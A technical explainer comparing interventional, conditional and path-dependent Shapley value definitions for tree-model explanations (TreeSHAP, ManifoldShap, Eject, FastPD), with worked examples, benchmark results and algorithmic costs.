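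The interventional value is an average over background rows, so its convergence is straightforward. The conditional value is also a well-defined population quantity, but it is much harder to estimate. The most direct method averages the output over the training rows that match the known values exactly. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that this fails when the explained row shares no feature value with any other row, which is common with continuous features. Once one feature is known, the row matches only itself, so v jumps to f(x) and the first feature in the ordering gets the whole difference. Averaging over orderings then gives every feature the same attribution, regardless of the model. A tiny amount of noise in the features is enough to cause this in a dataset of 442 diabetes patients. Counting near matches avoids the problem, but the attributions then depend on how near a match has to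 be.

The path-dependent value also settles down as the training set grows, but, as shown earlier, its limit depends on the order of the splits.

### The case for setting inputs by hand

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that the interventional value is the right target.

1. The thing to explain is a computation, in which the inputs cause the output. It does not matter which real-world features cause which others.
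2. The inputs are separate from the things they measure. A bank's software normally copies an applicant's true income into the income field, but anyone could enter a different number there.
3. The value v(S) should measure the effect of fixing the inputs in S. It should therefore leave out any change in the output that comes from the other inputs.
4. Fixing some inputs does not affect the others, so these keep the joint distribution they have in the data.

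In the notation of causal inference, the effect of fixing the inputs in S is E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)], where Y is the model's output. By the last step, this equals E[f(x_S, X_S̄)], the interventional value. The conditional value differs because observing X_S = x_S also changes what we expect of the other inputs.

In one example, two binary features, X1 and X2, are always equal, and the model returns the first, f(x) = x₁. For the row (1,1), the output is 1 and the base value is 0.5. The interventional value gives the whole difference of 0.5 to X1. The conditional value gives 0.25 to each feature, although the model does not use X2.

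It is hard to dispute that a program's inputs can be set separately, but one can more easily reject the premise that only the computation matters. A patient who asks how losing weight would affect their risk is asking about a change in the world, and losing weight would probably change their blood pressure too. Answering this requires a causal model of the features, which neither path-dependent nor interventional TreeSHAP has.

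The numerical evidence from Janzing and colleagues adds little to their argument. They use linear models and take αⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]) as the correct attribution for a feature with coefficient αⱼ. The interventional value comes closer to this than the conditional value does, but the formula is exactly the interventional attribution for a linear model, so a reader who rejects their premises would also reject the benchmark.

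*The many Shapley values for model explanation* reaches a similar conclusion through axioms, each stated as a property of f. It compares the row being explained with a single background row, called a baseline. One axiom, Dummy, requires that null features get zero. Only the Shapley values for this comparison satisfy all the axioms. Averaging over many baselines, as interventional TreeSHAP does, preserves Dummy and linearity.

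The uniqueness proof requires f to have bounded derivatives, but a tree's output jumps at every threshold, so the result doesn't directly cover trees. The axioms still hold for them. Averaging can also break symmetry. For the function x + y, two features with the same value get different attributions if their means differ. Janzing and colleagues do not consider this a fault, because the feature further from its mean does more to move the output away from the output's mean.

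### Inputs that could not occur

Some mixed rows combine values that no real person could have. For example, if age is known and employment history is absent, a 25-year-old can be assigned 40 years of work experience. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, treat the conditional value as the true one. They warn that methods which assume independent features "may give very wrong explanations", even for a simple linear model.

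Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, object that nobody knows how a model behaves on such rows, because it was never trained on anything like them. The "data manifold" is the region of the input space where realistic rows lie. Outside this region, a single tree still returns one of its leaf values, so its output stays within their range. But a leaf's box usually extends far beyond the training rows inside it, so the output for an impossible row comes from whichever real rows share its box.

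One of their experiments uses an isolation forest, an ensemble of trees that detects outliers. In 99% of the rows, all 20 features are noisy copies of the same hidden binary value. In the outliers, the first five features copy the opposite value. The forest classifies every row correctly, and a good explanation of an outlier should give the five largest attributions to the five reversed features. The interventional value fails to do this for about a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest, while the conditional value fails far less often.

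The errors arise because mixing creates new outliers. If the known features come from a row with hidden value 0 and the absent ones from a row with hidden value 1, the mixed row's features are inconsistent with each other, and the forest flags it. The interventional attributions arguably describe the forest correctly, since it does give these outputs, but they explain poorly why this row stands out among real rows.

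A model can also be trained so that the interventional value doesn't show its use of a sensitive feature. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The two versions make the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. The interventional attribution to sex fell to zero, while the conditional attributions were similar for both versions. If other features reveal a person's sex, a model can discriminate without using the sex field.

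Unlike the interventional value, the conditional value satisfies a stricter invariance, giving the same attributions to models that agree on all realistic rows, even if they differ elsewhere.

This stricter invariance is incompatible with the null-feature requirement. Because the two features are always equal, the models f(x) = x₁ and g(x) = x₂ agree on all real data, so the stricter invariance requires the same attributions in both models. But X2 is null in f and X1 is null in g, so both features would have to get zero in both models, and the attributions could not add up to 0.5. Better estimation therefore can't resolve the dispute, which is partly a choice between two reasonable requirements.

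Two of the authors who made the case for intervention later looked for a compromise. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, still fix the known inputs and draw the others without regard to them, but they average the output only over mixed rows that fall in a realistic region Z:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S),\,X\in Z\bigr]$$

In practice, ManifoldShap uses a classifier trained to recognise unrealistic rows to decide which mixed rows to include. Changing the model outside Z, the set of realistic rows, then has no effect on the attributions.

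One test of ManifoldShap uses a function that depends only on X1, where X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.85. The interventional value ranks X1 first for every row. ManifoldShap ranks X2 first for 4% of rows, and the conditional value does so for more than 30%. A second test changes the function so that it also depends on X2, but only outside the region that holds 99.9% of the data. The interventional value then ranks X2 first for more than half of the rows, compared with about 10% for ManifoldShap.

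Another test uses records of 6,172 criminal defendants and a classifier that relies only on race for realistic rows and only on two invented columns for all others. The interventional value ranks an invented column first more often than race, while ManifoldShap never ranks one first. The classifier does use these columns, as the interventional value indicates, but only for rows that don't describe real people.

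Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that ManifoldShap gives up some causal accuracy for this robustness. The example with two equal features shows how large the loss can be. Only (0,0) and (1,1) are realistic there, so when X2 is fixed at 1, the only mixed rows left have X1 = 1. ManifoldShap therefore gives X2 an attribution of 0.25, the same as the conditional value, even though the model ignores X2.

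ManifoldShap is also slower for trees, because it can't use the fast interventional algorithm. That algorithm averages separate comparisons with single background rows. ManifoldShap divides by the share of mixed rows that are realistic, which differs between coalitions, so its result is no longer such an average.

### True to the model or true to the data

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* concludes that Shapley values are unsuitable for explaining models, except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply that interventional values are suitable when attributions should be "true to the model", and conditional values when they should be "true to the data".

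"True to the Model or True to the Data?" illustrates faithfulness to the model with a logistic regression that predicts loan defaults from LendingClub records. A rejected applicant wants to know what to change. The experiment ranks each applicant's features by Shapley value and sets them to their means one at a time, up to ten features. The predicted risk falls much faster with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one. This follows almost directly from the algebra, because a feature's interventional attribution in a linear model is exactly the drop in log-odds from setting that feature to its mean. Some of the ten features changed under the conditional ranking barely affect the score.

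One experiment on faithfulness to the data uses measurements of gene activity in leukaemia patients. A drug response is simulated as the summed activity of 40 genes, picked at random from 1,000, plus noise. A Lasso, a linear model that tends to select one feature from a correlated group and ignore the rest, is then fitted to predict the response. Ranking the genes by conditional attribution recovers more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional attribution. A biologist has little interest in which of several correlated genes the Lasso selected, so here it helps to give credit to genes the model doesn't use.

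The biologist can also get this benefit without conditional values. Chen and colleagues repeated the test with an Elastic Net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features, and its interventional ranking did about as well as the Lasso's conditional ranking. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while computing the conditional values took six hours on a laptop.

A third example shows how conditional attributions depend on which features the user includes. A linear model uses age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference to predict death within five years. If the user adds body mass index, which is not an input, to the features being explained, it gets a non-zero conditional attribution and the attributions of the others shrink. This can help an auditor who suspects that the model relies on a stand-in for a sensitive feature, but it would mislead someone who reads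 the attributions as a list of what the model uses.

### Where the path-dependent value stands

The path-dependent value suits neither purpose well. The 2018 TreeSHAP paper introduced it as an estimate of the conditional value, and critics on both sides of the dispute have rejected it. Janzing and colleagues consider the conditional value the wrong target and list that paper among the attempts to improve SHAP by getting closer to it, though they note that the software has since changed. Frye and colleagues prefer the conditional value but find that TreeSHAP does not compute it.

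Their evidence comes from a random forest that predicts whether people have used LSD from ten yes-or-no features about other drugs. So few distinct rows are possible that they could calculate conditional values directly from the data. As a check, they trained a separate forest for each of the 1,024 coalitions and measured how much accuracy each feature added, and the results agreed with the conditional values. TreeSHAP's attributions were closer to the interventional values than to the conditional ones, but they were larger for the most predictive feature and somewhat smaller for the others. Frye and colleagues explain that trees tend to split on the most predictive feature first and that TreeSHAP gives early splits more weight. The direction of this bias depends on how the features are correlated, as in the Tree A example.

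The labels in the literature remain unreliable. Campbell, Roder and colleagues (2021), in *Exact Shapley Values for Local and Model-True Explanations of Decision Tree Ensembles*, call path-dependent TreeSHAP "observational". They also reverse Chen and colleagues' terms, calling the interventional value true to the data and the observational value true to the model. The ambiguous wording in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, mentioned earlier, shows that the confusion lasted into 2026.

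The path-dependent value is defensible because it needs no extra data, weights branches by how often training rows took them, and can be read as a description of the fitted tree. Needing no extra data can matter a great deal when someone receives a model without its training data. But that is a convenience, and it does not make the covers (the counts of training rows that reached each node) sufficient for a faithful attribution.

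Path-dependent TreeSHAP weights branches by observed frequency, but this does not protect against unrealistic inputs. Suppose a tree splits on X1 and then on X2 on both sides, so that each combination has its own leaf. When only X2 = 1 is known, path-dependent TreeSHAP gives half of the weight to the leaf for (0,1), although only 10 of the 50 rows with X2 = 1 reach it. Interventional TreeSHAP gives that leaf the same weight.

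*The many Shapley values for model explanation* reports that Scott Lundberg, the first author of the TreeSHAP papers, explained in an email that path-dependent TreeSHAP implicitly assumes the features follow "the distribution generated by the tree". If so, the path-dependent value might be the correct conditional value for a slightly different population.

For Tree A, such a population is the earlier dataset in which 40 of the 50 rows with X1 = 0 have X2 = 1, so that the features are independent and all three values agree. But X2 is 1 in 80% of all rows in that dataset, when the true share is 50%. Tree B, which comes from the same 100 rows as Tree A, implies a population in which X1 is 1 in 80% of rows and X2 is 1 in 50%.

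For other trees, no such population exists. The earlier tree that computes 5·X1 + 5·X2 has a leaf for each combination of X1 and X2, so the real distribution over the four combinations is the only one consistent with its leaf covers. For the row (1,1), the recursion returns the conditional value, 9, when only X1 is known, but the interventional value, 7.5, when only X2 is known. It therefore doesn't consistently match either definition, even under the tree's own distribution.

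Path-dependent TreeSHAP is exactly true only if read literally, as describing a tree that picks a branch at random, with weighted probabilities, at every split on an absent feature. That description may interest someone studying the tree as a data structure, but it is less useful to someone affected by the predictions.

*On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* notes that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in the United States requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the main factors behind the decision. The main factor differs between the paper's two nearly tied trees for 27% of the data, the rows with the lowest output. If the output were a credit score, these applicants would be rejected first, and the reason they received would depend on which tree the lender happened to train.

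This also makes path-dependent values easier to manipulate. A developer can change them by rearranging the trees' splits without changing the model's outputs, so no test of those outputs could reveal the manipulation. To manipulate interventional values, a developer has to change the model's outputs on unrealistic rows, which an auditor could discover by running the model on such rows.

### Estimating the conditional value for trees

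Attributions that are true to the data require a better estimate than cover provides. The two row-counting estimators of Amoukou and colleagues are candidates. The Leaf estimator can handle continuous features directly, while the one that counts exact matches requires the user to sort each continuous feature into bins first, for example ten.

The Leaf estimator was tested on a random forest trained on 10,000 rows with five normally distributed features, each pair with a correlation of 0.7. Because the distribution was known, the true conditional attributions could be computed by simulation. For each of 1,000 new rows, every feature's error was divided by the size of its true attribution, and the results were added up. The total averaged 3.31 for path-dependent TreeSHAP and 0.90 for the Leaf estimator, or about 66% and 18% per feature. Features whose true attribution is close to zero can dominate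 this measure, so the percentages probably overstate the typical error. The gap was smaller for rankings, where path-dependent TreeSHAP identified 86% of the highest and lowest three attributions and the Leaf estimator identified 94%. Path-dependent TreeSHAP did well when the features were independent and fell further behind as the correlation rose.

The improvement takes much more computing time. The Leaf estimator's running time grows exponentially with tree depth in the worst case, and the estimator has to go through the data for every leaf. For 1,000 rows of census data, it took 64 seconds, compared with 3.3 seconds for TreeSHAP. With 500 features, it took 65 seconds, compared with 0.1 seconds for TreeSHAP.

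The Leaf estimator also misses part of the conditional value. If a tree that computes 10·X2 splits only on X2, its leaves have no bounds on X1, so knowing X1 changes no count. In the running example, v({1}) stays at 5 although the conditional value is 8, and X1 gets 0 instead of 1.5. Amoukou and colleagues show that the estimator is consistent if the leaves shrink to points as the data grow, but leaves never shrink in the direction of a feature that the tree does not use. The estimator therefore gives such a null feature an attribution of 0 even when its conditional Shapley value is nonzero.

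A correct conditional method for an ensemble therefore has to consider every feature in every tree. Sundararajan and Najmi report that conditional attributions don't add up across trees, but their example, which combines the functions y² and x, leaves x out of the game for y² and y out of the game for x. If both features take part in both games, y gets 11.25 from y² and 2 from x, and the total of 13.25 equals its attribution for the combined function.

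Amoukou and colleagues also identify a problem with categories such as occupation, which software often converts into several yes-or-no columns. Users commonly add up the columns' attributions to get one number for the category. This sum generally differs from the attribution the category would get as a single feature, and it can even have the opposite sign. To get the single-feature attribution, the columns have to enter and leave coalitions together. The sum differs because splitting the category changes the number of players in the game, so interventional attributions have the same problem.

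### Stopping at the first absent feature

Both TreeSHAP settings can give credit to features that the model did not use for a particular prediction. Amoukou and colleagues describe a model that uses X1 and X2 when X5 is at most 0, and X3 and X4 otherwise. Even for a row with X5 below 0, X3 and X4 generally get non-zero attributions, because some coalitions leave out X5 and their values then depend on the part of the model that uses X3 and X4.

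Campbell and colleagues consider this unfaithful. They propose that a feature should get zero if the row's path through the tree does not test it, a property they call "local dummy player". Their method, Eject, achieves this by giving every internal node a value, just as each leaf has one. The row follows its usual path until it reaches a split on an absent feature, and v(S) is the value of that node, so branches the row does not take never enter the calculation. If the feature at the root is absent, the tree contributes only its root value, whichever other features are present.

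Requiring that a feature get zero whenever the row's path doesn't test it conflicts with implementation invariance, because two trees can compute the same function but test different features for the same row. Consider the row (0,0), which gets an output of 0 when the mean is 4. If attributions must add up to the difference, they sum to −4. Tree A tests only X1 for this row, so X1 must get −4 and X2 zero. Tree B computes the same function but tests only X2 for this row, so X2 must get −4 and X1 zero. Defining the requirement through the function instead doesn't help. Changing either feature alone leaves the output at 0, so both features would get zero and the attributions wouldn't sum to −4. The interventional value is −2 for each feature.

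Eject also favours the feature at the root more strongly than path-dependent TreeSHAP does. For the row (1,1), the node values along Tree A's path are 4, 8 and 10. When only X2 is known, Eject stops at the root, so v({2}) is 4. As a result, X1 gets an attribution of 5 and X2 gets 1. In Tree B, X1 gets 1 and X2 gets 5. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* gives another pair of equivalent trees for which Eject's attributions differ.

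The problem remains when the features are independent. With 25 rows for each combination of feature values, the path-dependent, interventional and conditional methods all give 3.75 to each feature, whichever tree is used. But Eject gives 5 to the feature at the root and 2.5 to the other.

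## How large the differences are in measured cases

Trees can easily be constructed for which the two settings rank features differently or even give an attribution opposite signs. How often this happens in ordinary trained models matters because Wettenstein and colleagues describe the path-dependent setting as the most widely used in practice. Only a few studies have run both settings on the same models. In these studies, global feature rankings often barely change between settings, while estimates of interactions can change a great deal. There is much less evidence about explanations of single predictions, which are TreeSHAP's main purpose.

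### Simulations with a known answer

*Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* contains the most detailed comparison. It introduces FastPD, an algorithm that computes interventional values from any number of background rows. In the paper's main simulation, two features follow a normal distribution with variance 1 and correlation 0.3, and the outcome is x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂ plus random noise. The researchers generated 100 datasets of 500 rows and 100 of 5,000, and tuned an XGBoost model on each, with trees up to six levels deep. They then compared the estimated attributions of x₁ with the model's true interventional attributions, which they could calculate because they had chosen the features' distribution.

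Using ten times as many rows did not reduce the mean squared error of path-dependent TreeSHAP. FastPD's error fell substantially as the background grew, and the results suggest that an accurate estimate may need more than 100 background rows.

The paper plots these errors without listing them, but a calculation by hand shows roughly how large they can be. Suppose that the model has learned the function exactly, and that a tree first splits on X1 until it has pinned down its value and only then splits on X2. As with Tree A, the path-dependent v({1}) is then the conditional value and v({2}) is the interventional one. With correlation ρ, the attributions of X1 are

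$$\phi_1^{\text{int}}=x_1+x_1x_2-\rho,\qquad \phi_1^{\text{path}}=\phi_1^{\text{int}}+\tfrac12\rho x_1+\rho x_1^2$$

Averaged over all rows, the squared difference between the path-dependent and interventional values is 3.25ρ². The interventional estimate also has an error because it uses a sample of R background rows, and its mean squared error is (4 − ρ²)/R.

| Mean squared error for X1 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.7 |
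|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, X1 split first | 0.29 | 1.59 |
| Interventional, 50 background rows | 0.078 | 0.070 |
| Interventional, 100 background rows | 0.039 | 0.035 |
| Interventional, 500 background rows | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| Interventional, 5,000 background rows | 0.0008 | 0.0007 |

At a correlation of 0.3, about 13 background rows would be enough to match the path-dependent setting. But this tree is an extreme case. Real trees alternate between features, which cancels some of the errors, so the tuned models probably had smaller path-dependent errors than the table shows.

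The average also hides large differences between rows. At a correlation of 0.3, a row with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0 has an interventional attribution of 1.7 for X1 and a path-dependent one of 3.2. For a row with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −0.8, the two attributions are −0.10 and 0.35, so the sign changes. Such sign changes occur only when an attribution is small.

In further simulations with two features and correlations of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, path-dependent attributions were biased and FastPD's were not. With eight features, six of which had no effect on the outcome, the path-dependent setting did noticeably worse at a correlation of 0.7, while FastPD was hardly affected. Path-dependent estimates were still reliable when the features were uncorrelated, apart from the extra sampling noise described earlier.

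### Ninety-six real datasets

*Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* also compares the two approaches on 96 public OpenML datasets, 35 for regression and 61 for classification. For each dataset, the researchers tuned an XGBoost model with at most 200 trees and a maximum depth of 5. They then split the model's output into the main effects of the features and the interactions between them, and measured the importance of each component as its average absolute value over the rows.

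The comparison uses FastPD with all rows as background data as the reference and covers every component that ranked in the top five under at least one method. The cover-weighted method differed from the reference by more than 30% in the importance of at least one component in 33 of the 96 datasets. FastPD differed by that much in 18 datasets with 50 background rows and in 9 with 100 rows. A random 100 rows therefore usually estimated the interventional value more closely than covers from the whole dataset.

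These numbers measure how far each method is from the interventional value over the available rows, so someone who prefers the conditional value would not find them persuasive. Ten of the 96 models consisted of single-split trees, for which the two settings always agree.

The size of the gap varies enormously between datasets, as these examples show.

| Dataset | Component | All rows | 100 rows | Cover-weighted |
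|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure (physiochemical_protein) | F1 | 5.01 | 5.07 | 1.38 |
| California house prices | latitude | 93,530 | 90,150 | 53,530 |
| US counties (space_ga) | houses with population | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Breast cancer (wdbc) | V21 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.47 |
| Credit risk (credit-g) | loan duration | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Simulated robot arm (kin8nm) | theta3 | 0.126 | 0.133 | 0.125 |

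A large numerical gap does not always change the ranking. In the breast cancer data, the cover-weighted method raises the importance of four of the five leading features by more than 30%, but the top three stay in the same order. In the ship engine data (naval_propulsion_plant), the leading feature changes. With all rows, the exit pressure of the high-pressure turbine has an importance of 0.0171, slightly above the 0.0157 for the air temperature at the compressor outlet. The cover-weighted method reverses their order, giving 0.0080 and 0.0139.

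The top component changes in at least 10 of the 61 classification datasets. Some of these are near-ties that any small error could reverse, but others are not. In the satellite image data (satimage), the top component drops in importance from 1.03 to 0.33 and falls to last among the seven listed.

The satellite data also show a weakness of the benchmark. When there are more than two classes, XGBoost produces a separate score for each class, and the experiment explains the sum of these scores. Few users would want that sum explained, and the gap for a single class could be larger or smaller. About half of the 25 classification datasets with a gap above 30% have more than two classes.

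### Why a gap in the components is not a gap in the Shapley values

With two features, each Shapley value is a main effect, v({1}) − v(∅) or v({2}) − v(∅), plus half the interaction. An error in v({1}) shifts the main effect of X1 by its full amount and the interaction by the same amount in the opposite direction, so it changes the Shapley value of X1 by only half as much. The benchmark therefore does not show that path-dependent Shapley values are off by more than 30% in a third of models.

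Errors can also cancel in the Shapley values while remaining in the components, as Tree A and Tree B show for the row (1,1).

| | Main effect of X1 | Main effect of X2 | Interaction | Shapley value of X1 | Shapley value of X2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree A, path-dependent | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Tree B, path-dependent | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Average of both trees, path-dependent | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
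| Either tree, interventional | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

In the averaged ensemble, the path-dependent Shapley values equal the interventional ones exactly, but the interaction is only a quarter of its interventional size because the path-dependent setting moves most of it into the main effects. A model for one of the 33 datasets with a large gap could therefore have nearly identical Shapley values in both settings. A small gap with very different Shapley values is less likely, because Shapley values are sums of components, although many small errors could add up.

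The simulation with two normally distributed features shows the same problem in a main effect. The path-dependent estimate for X1 is wrong mainly away from the centre of the data. The extreme tree from the earlier calculation suggests why, as its main-effect error is ρx₁ + 2ρx₁². The error is zero at x₁ = 0, but at x₁ = 2 and a correlation of 0.3 it is 3.0, more than twice the true main effect of 1.4. This error turns a straight line into a curve, which a user could easily mistake for something the model had learned.

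At a correlation of 0.7, FastPD still described the fitted model accurately, but the model no longer matched the function that generated the data. This limited what FastPD's attributions could reveal about that function.

### Husbands and wives in the Adult data

The Adult dataset, which records whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, shows how this can affect an interpretation. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* trained a model of 100 trees of depth 6 on this dataset and examined the interaction between age and relationship, a feature whose categories include husband and wife.

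With FastPD, the interaction effect of being of prime working age is slightly positive for husbands and close to zero or slightly negative for wives. The cover-weighted method gives an effect of zero for both, so someone relying on it would conclude that the model treats age the same way for husbands and wives in this age range. The effect is small, but the error matters to anyone checking the model for bias between men and women.

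A comparison of rankings would not have revealed this difference. The benchmark also includes Adult, with a separately tuned model, and both methods rank the same four components highest, in the same order: age, capital gains, never having married, and education. The largest difference in importance is 20%, for education, so Adult is not one of the 33 datasets above the threshold.

### Base values

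The path-dependent setting has the advantage for base values. If cover is a row count, the path-dependent base value is the mean prediction over all the rows, so in the benchmark it exactly equals the base value from the full background. The base value from a small background sample can be far from this mean. In the data on football players (fifa), the base value is 9,020 with all rows, 9,309 with 100 rows and 15,910 with 50.

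The same thing happens in classifiers. In Adult, the mean log-odds are −2.07 (a probability of 11%), but the samples of 100 and 50 rows give −2.57 (7%) and −2.70 (6%). With 100 background rows, the base value is off by more than 30% in seven of the 61 classification datasets, and the benchmark's count of nine doesn't include these seven. Percentages exaggerate some of these errors because log-odds can be close to zero, but an error in the base value still carries over to the attributions.

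The exact agreement in classifiers also shows that the benchmark did not use the covers that XGBoost stores, which are sums of hessians and would generally have produced a different base value. The benchmark therefore measures only the effect of the path-dependent calculation. A user who runs TreeSHAP on an XGBoost classifier also gets the effect of the hessian weights, and the combined effect could be larger.

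### Studies that find little difference

*Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (Padi, Morampudi and colleagues, 2026) compares both settings on XGBoost models that predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. The models use 13 features, such as response time and earlier accuracy, and the larger of the two datasets has 2.6 million answers from 18,022 students. Rankings of the features by overall importance were almost the same across training folds, random seeds and TreeSHAP settings, with rank correlations between 0.989 and 1.000. With 13 features, swapping two pairs of neighbouring features in the ranking gives a correlation of 0.989.

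This happened despite strong correlations among the features. In the larger dataset, a student's position in the question sequence has a correlation of 0.92 with the session number, and the two time-gap features have a correlation of 0.77. Sarpong and Commey warn that different value functions can produce contradictory explanations for tabular data, where features such as age, customer tenure and account balance are often highly correlated. The student models show that high correlations do not always change a global ranking.

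A global ranking is an easy test to pass, however. It averages the size of each attribution over many answers, so shifts in opposite directions for different students can cancel. A feature far more important than the next one will also keep its rank even if its attributions change by a third. Padi and colleagues treat using both settings as a diagnostic, not a remedy for correlated features. Duplicated answers in one of their datasets apparently mattered more, as removing them reordered the explanation results.

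Campbell and colleagues compared individual attributions from the two TreeSHAP settings and from Eject, the method that stops at the first absent feature. In one experiment, they simulated 13 features that differed between two groups by varying amounts, once without correlations and once with a covariance of 0.5 between every pair, and trained a random forest on 30 cases from each group. In another, they trained a forest of 1,000 trees to predict death using 27 features from health survey data on 500 people. They report that the two TreeSHAP settings gave "nearly identical results" compared with how much either differed from Eject.

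The comparison with Eject is a lenient test of how closely the two TreeSHAP settings agree. In a boosted model trained on the same survey, path-dependent TreeSHAP gave age an attribution about 50% larger than Eject did for some patients, so a gap between the TreeSHAP settings could look small by comparison and still matter to a patient. The result is still plausible for random forests, because different trees have different features near the root and the shifts due to split order partly cancel. Boosted trees, like those in the benchmark of 96 datasets, usually vary less in this way.

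### Bias in one setting, noise in the other

Switching to the interventional setting removes the error from cover but adds sampling error if the background is small. *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models* measured this kind of error for a model that predicts risks of radiotherapy in breast cancer. Across different random backgrounds of 30 cases, the feature rankings had a mean correlation of only 0.592, and the average overlap between two top-ten lists was equivalent to about six shared features. The paper used a sampling-based version of SHAP on a rule-based model, so some of the instability may come from sampling coalitions, which interventional TreeSHAP avoids.

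In these results, switching the TreeSHAP setting changed the student models' rankings far less than changing the background changed the radiotherapy rankings. The two models have little in common, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that 30 background rows are too few for interventional attributions to be very useful. Using 300 rows instead would cut the mean squared error from sampling by a factor of ten, but no similar change reduces the path-dependent bias.

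### What predicts a large gap

In theory, the gap should be large when features in the same tree are correlated, when trees are deep and when the model contains strong interactions. Only correlation has been tested directly, in the simulations that raised it from 0 to 0.7 while keeping the target function the same.

The benchmark gives some indirect evidence that the two methods differ substantially only when features are correlated. In three of the regression datasets, the importance of every listed component differs by less than 4% between the methods, although the trees are five levels deep and interactions are among the leading components in two of the datasets. All three datasets come from computer simulations, two of robot arms and one of an electricity grid, and their input features are probably close to independent. Depth and interactions therefore seem to cause little difference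 on their own.

The classification results in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* differ clearly between very shallow trees and deeper ones.

| Maximum tree depth after tuning | Classification datasets | Datasets with a gap above 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 11 | 2 |
| 3 | 10 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 |
| 5 | 24 | 11 |

A gap above 30% occurs in 2 of the 19 datasets with a tree depth of 1 or 2, and in 23 of the 42 with deeper trees. There is no sign of a further increase beyond a depth of 3. Tuning set the depth separately for each dataset, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth. Datasets that need deep trees may also have more correlated features or stronger interactions, and the table doesn't contain enough information to separate these explanations.

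The best evidence on interactions is the calculation with x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂. The error in the attribution of X1 has two parts, ρx₁/2 from the additive term x₂ and ρx₁² from the interaction. The interaction accounts for 92% of the mean squared error. Its coefficient is twice that of the additive term, but it would still account for three quarters if the coefficients were equal.

A cleaner experiment would rebuild one trained model's trees with a different order of splits, leaving every prediction unchanged. Interventional attributions would stay the same, so any change in the path-dependent ones would come from the order of the splits alone. Repeating this for many rows would also show how often the top feature or the sign of an attribution changes. The benchmark cannot show sign changes because it averages absolute values.

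## What interventional estimation costs and how far the gap has closed

Wettenstein and colleagues, who developed Quadrature-TreeSHAP, attribute the popularity of the path-dependent setting to its speed. The difference could be enormous with the original algorithms and a large background dataset. Both settings have since become much faster, and most of the difference has gone for trees of moderate depth.

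### The original costs

Explaining n rows with T trees of depth D and L leaves per tree takes O(nTLD²) time with the original path-dependent algorithm and O(nTLR) time with the original interventional algorithm, where R is the number of background rows. The interventional algorithm therefore needs about R/D² times as many operations.

Suppose a model has 100 trees of depth 6, each with 64 leaves, and a user wants to explain 10,000 rows.

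| Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|
| Path-dependent | 10,000 × 100 × 64 × 36 = 2.3 billion |
| Interventional, 100 background rows | 10,000 × 100 × 64 × 100 = 6.4 billion |
| Interventional, 10,000 background rows | 10,000 × 100 × 64 × 10,000 = 640 billion |

With 100 background rows, the two settings are not far apart. Timings of the SHAP package in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* agree, for XGBoost models with 100 trees of depth 6. For 118,108 rows of credit card fraud data, the path-dependent setting took 151 seconds and the interventional setting with 100 background rows took 177. For almost 3 million rows of network intrusion data, they took 51 and 90 minutes. (The paper's text swaps the numbers of explained and background rows for the fraud data, but its time estimates only work out this way round.)

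A larger background reduces sampling error but increases runtime. The intrusion data include 4.9 million rows that could serve as background, and the original interventional algorithm would take an estimated 8 years to use them all.

### Summarising the background once

The original algorithm's running time depends on the product of n and R because it compares every explained row with every background row. Most of this work is repeated, since two background rows that pass the tests for the same features on the path to a leaf have the same effect on the attributions from that leaf. An algorithm can therefore count the background rows with each pattern of passes and failures once and reuse the counts for every explained row. Its running time then has separate terms for n and R.

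The path to the leaf of Tree A with output 10 has tests on X1 and X2. Of the 100 background rows, 40 pass both tests, 10 pass only the one on X1, 10 pass only the one on X2, and 40 pass neither. Calculating the leaf's contribution to the SHAP values requires only these four counts from the background, and four counts would still be enough with 5 million rows.

Zern, Broelemann and Kasneci published PLTreeSHAP in 2023. It processes all background rows together, which removes the product of n and R from the running time.

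1. Send all background rows through the tree and summarise them at each leaf. This takes O(RL) time per tree.
2. For an explained row, find out at each leaf which features on the path it passes. Call their number k, out of D.
3. Consider the background patterns that could matter at this leaf. A background row has to pass the D − k features that the explained row fails, or no mixed row can reach the leaf. On the other k features it can pass or fail, which leaves 2ᵏ patterns.
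4. Add up the contributions of these patterns, weighted by how many background rows have each one.

In a complete tree whose paths never repeat a feature, an explained row passes exactly k of the D tests at D!/(k!(D−k)!) leaves. Summing 2ᵏ over all leaves gives 3ᴰ patterns per tree, which explains the running time of O(RTL + nT3ᴰD). PLTreeSHAP does this work for every explained row, and 3ᴰ grows from 729 at depth 6 to 531,441 at depth 12.

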